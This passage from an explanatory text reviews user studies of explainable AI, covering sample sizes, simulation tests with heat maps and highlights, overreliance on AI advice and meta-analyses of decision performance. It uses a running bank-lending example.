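The bank needs fewer people if it asks each one several questions. But 20 answers from one person give it less information than one answer from each of 20 people, because someone who has misread the letter will tend to repeat the mistake. The number of people needed then depends on how much average scores vary from person to person. Baer and colleagues asked each person 20 questions and planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points. With that much variation, the bank could detect its 12-point rise with about 33 people per group. But the standard deviation was 23.7 points in the group that saw the best explanations, and with that much variation the bank would need about 62 people per group.

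*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis, which estimates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect. When a small study finds that an explanation made no difference, the explanation may still have helped.

### What simulation tests have found

Hase and Bansal's experiment was the first to combine separate test cases, a comparison without explanations, models that were wrong half the time, and compulsory answers. They ran 39 tests with 32 students, who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same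 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new cases.

Two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped in at least one test. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent. Prototype explanations, which show a similar case that the model has learned, raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by nearly 10 points, from about 63 per cent. A composite of four methods had no clear effect, although students rated it among the best.

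These two successes are somewhat uncertain. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, and at the 5 per cent level about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The failures are uncertain too, because an experiment with so few students could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

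Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people, and put different people in each group. Participants studied 15 images in three rounds, with the model's answer and usually a heat map, and after each round predicted the model's answers to new images without heat maps. The table shows the percentage they got right after the last round, for two of the six methods and both comparison groups:

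| Heat maps during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

The heat maps helped people discover that the wolf model relied on the background. Over all three rounds, three of the six methods clearly helped with the wolves, and three with the leaves, which came from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. None clearly helped with the foxes, which were of two species that the model often confused. Colin and colleagues think the problem is the same as with the chest X-ray, since a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show which ear shape mattered. In their data, heat maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike.

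They also found that standard measures of faithfulness didn't predict which heat maps would help people. This is a problem for functionally-grounded evaluation, but the methods differed in other ways, such as how complicated their maps looked.

#### How accurate an explanation has to be

Baer and colleagues varied accuracy alone. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A line belonged to class A if one short stretch of it contained a peak, and to class B if that stretch contained a valley. A coloured highlight marked the stretch, and it could stay on the screen during the test because it didn't show which class was correct.

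One group saw highlights that covered the right stretch completely, and the other three saw highlights that were 85, 70 or 55 per cent accurate. The group with perfect highlights predicted 69 per cent of the answers correctly, and the others predicted 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but highlights that were 70 per cent accurate were clearly worse than perfect ones. Reducing accuracy further, to 55 per cent, made little difference. Since every group had some explanation, the experiment can't show whether a poor highlight is worse than none.

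Even with perfect highlights, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right. When asked what the AI looked for, 12 of these 23 correctly mentioned peaks or valleys, nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known more than they could put into words. Others may have found a wrong rule that usually worked, like the reader who thinks any number of loans up to four will pass.

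#### Different tests, different results

People can also do well without using the explanation. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), some participants ignored the explanations and tried to work out the model's rule from the data, and nine looked only at the largest or smallest inputs. On a counterfactual task, people with one type of explanation found successful strategies that didn't rely on it. This is another reason to include a group without explanations and to ask people how they reached their answers.

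The kind of question also affects how well people appear to understand a system. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested people's understanding of a system that makes recommendations to groups. Participants took about 50 seconds to predict a recommendation, under 40 to judge whether one was an error, and nearly two minutes to answer a counterfactual question. They found the counterfactual questions hardest, and these required several predictions in a row. The error questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have produced a higher score on them than on the other questions. A researcher who used only one of these tasks could misjudge how well people understood the system.

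It is therefore unsurprising that results vary. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that explanations generally improved how well people thought they understood, but had mixed effects on how well they did when tested.

Researchers now run similar tests on what language models say about themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models to predict how a model would behave. Language models are cheaper than volunteers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can predict another model's answer without using its explanation, for instance because they already know the subject. The bank shouldn't assume that a letter is clear to applicants because a chatbot passed the test.

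### Whether explanations improve decisions

In all these tests, the right answer is whatever the model does. But a clerk deciding whether to lend to A needs to judge whether A will repay. Researchers test how well people make such decisions by giving them an AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and comparing what they decide with the truth.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people use an AI system's advice, using three datasets and a system about as accurate as the participants. People who received the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

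Greater reliance is therefore not evidence of better decisions, since it is an improvement only if the advice is good. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations that give a range of values, such as "two to four loans" for A. People who saw these relied on the AI more than people without explanations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers hid important features.

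#### The cost of checking

Accepting an AI's wrong advice is called *overreliance*. Researchers have often blamed it on cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they could gain by it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task without help, so people had little reason to check.

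They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, where solving the maze alone took much more effort. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further, and so did paying people more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for hard mazes.

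These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable task because anyone can check a path by following it to the exit. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. In lending, for example, the clerk can check the arithmetic that gave A 41 points, but she can't verify from anything the bank has whether A would repay.

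Fok and Weld also distinguish two standards for judging a person's reliance on an AI. One is whether the person accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The other is whether relying on the AI was a sensible strategy given what the person knew. If a clerk judges 80 per cent of applicants correctly and a model judges 95 per cent correctly, it is sensible for her to follow the model. But if she always does, she relies on it wrongly in one case out of 20 by the first standard.

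#### What the combined evidence shows

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, though better than people without help. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, examined the effect of explanations in 33 studies in which people chose between answers. People who had both advice and explanations did better than people with no help by about half a standard deviation, but better than people with advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the gain over advice alone would be about 1.4 points. In the studies with the lowest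 risk of bias, this gain was 0.05 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. The effects of three types of explanation (feature importance, counterfactuals and examples) did not differ reliably.

A study needs about 1,940 people per group to detect an effect of 0.09 standard deviations with 80 per cent power. Few experiments are that large, which helps explain why their results conflict. These figures also don't measure whether people understood the models, because Haag left out studies in which people predicted what a model would do.

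Explanations may be more useful in some tasks than they are on average. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. The explanations helped more when the AI's confidence was high or the person's was low. People can reread a report, so this task may have allowed more checking than most.

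### Understanding the explanation and deciding no better

Suppose the bank's model gives the right recommendation for 80 of 100 applicants. The clerk has read its formula and can predict every recommendation, so she gets full marks for forward simulation. If she has no idea which 20 recommendations are wrong, the best she can do is accept them all. She then makes 80 correct decisions, the same number as if she had never seen the formula. If she overrules 20 recommendations at random, she will on average overrule 16 right ones and four wrong ones, and make only 68 correct decisions. She can improve on the model only if more than half of the recommendations she overrules are wrong.

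She can learn from the formula how the model works, but she needs to know where it fails. Similarly, in the experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the short formula for the prices of flats helped people predict the model's output but not use the model better.

An explanation can improve the clerk's decision if it contains something she can check. If it shows that the model counted a loan A has already paid off, the clerk can correct the score and accept A. She still can't verify that A will repay, but she has removed one cause of error. Fok and Weld's argument is convincing if checking part of a prediction in this way counts as verification, but too strong if the whole answer has to be verified.

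People can also make better decisions without understanding the model that advises them. A clerk who blindly follows a model more accurate than she is will improve her results. Most of the improvement of half a standard deviation in Haag's analysis seems to come from the advice itself.

For applicants, a simpler cause of the gap between understanding and deciding can be a lack of money. A may know that she would pass with four loans but be unable to afford to pay one off. If the bank judged its letter only by how many applicants passed at the next attempt, it would count the letter as unsuccessful in her case, even though she understood it.
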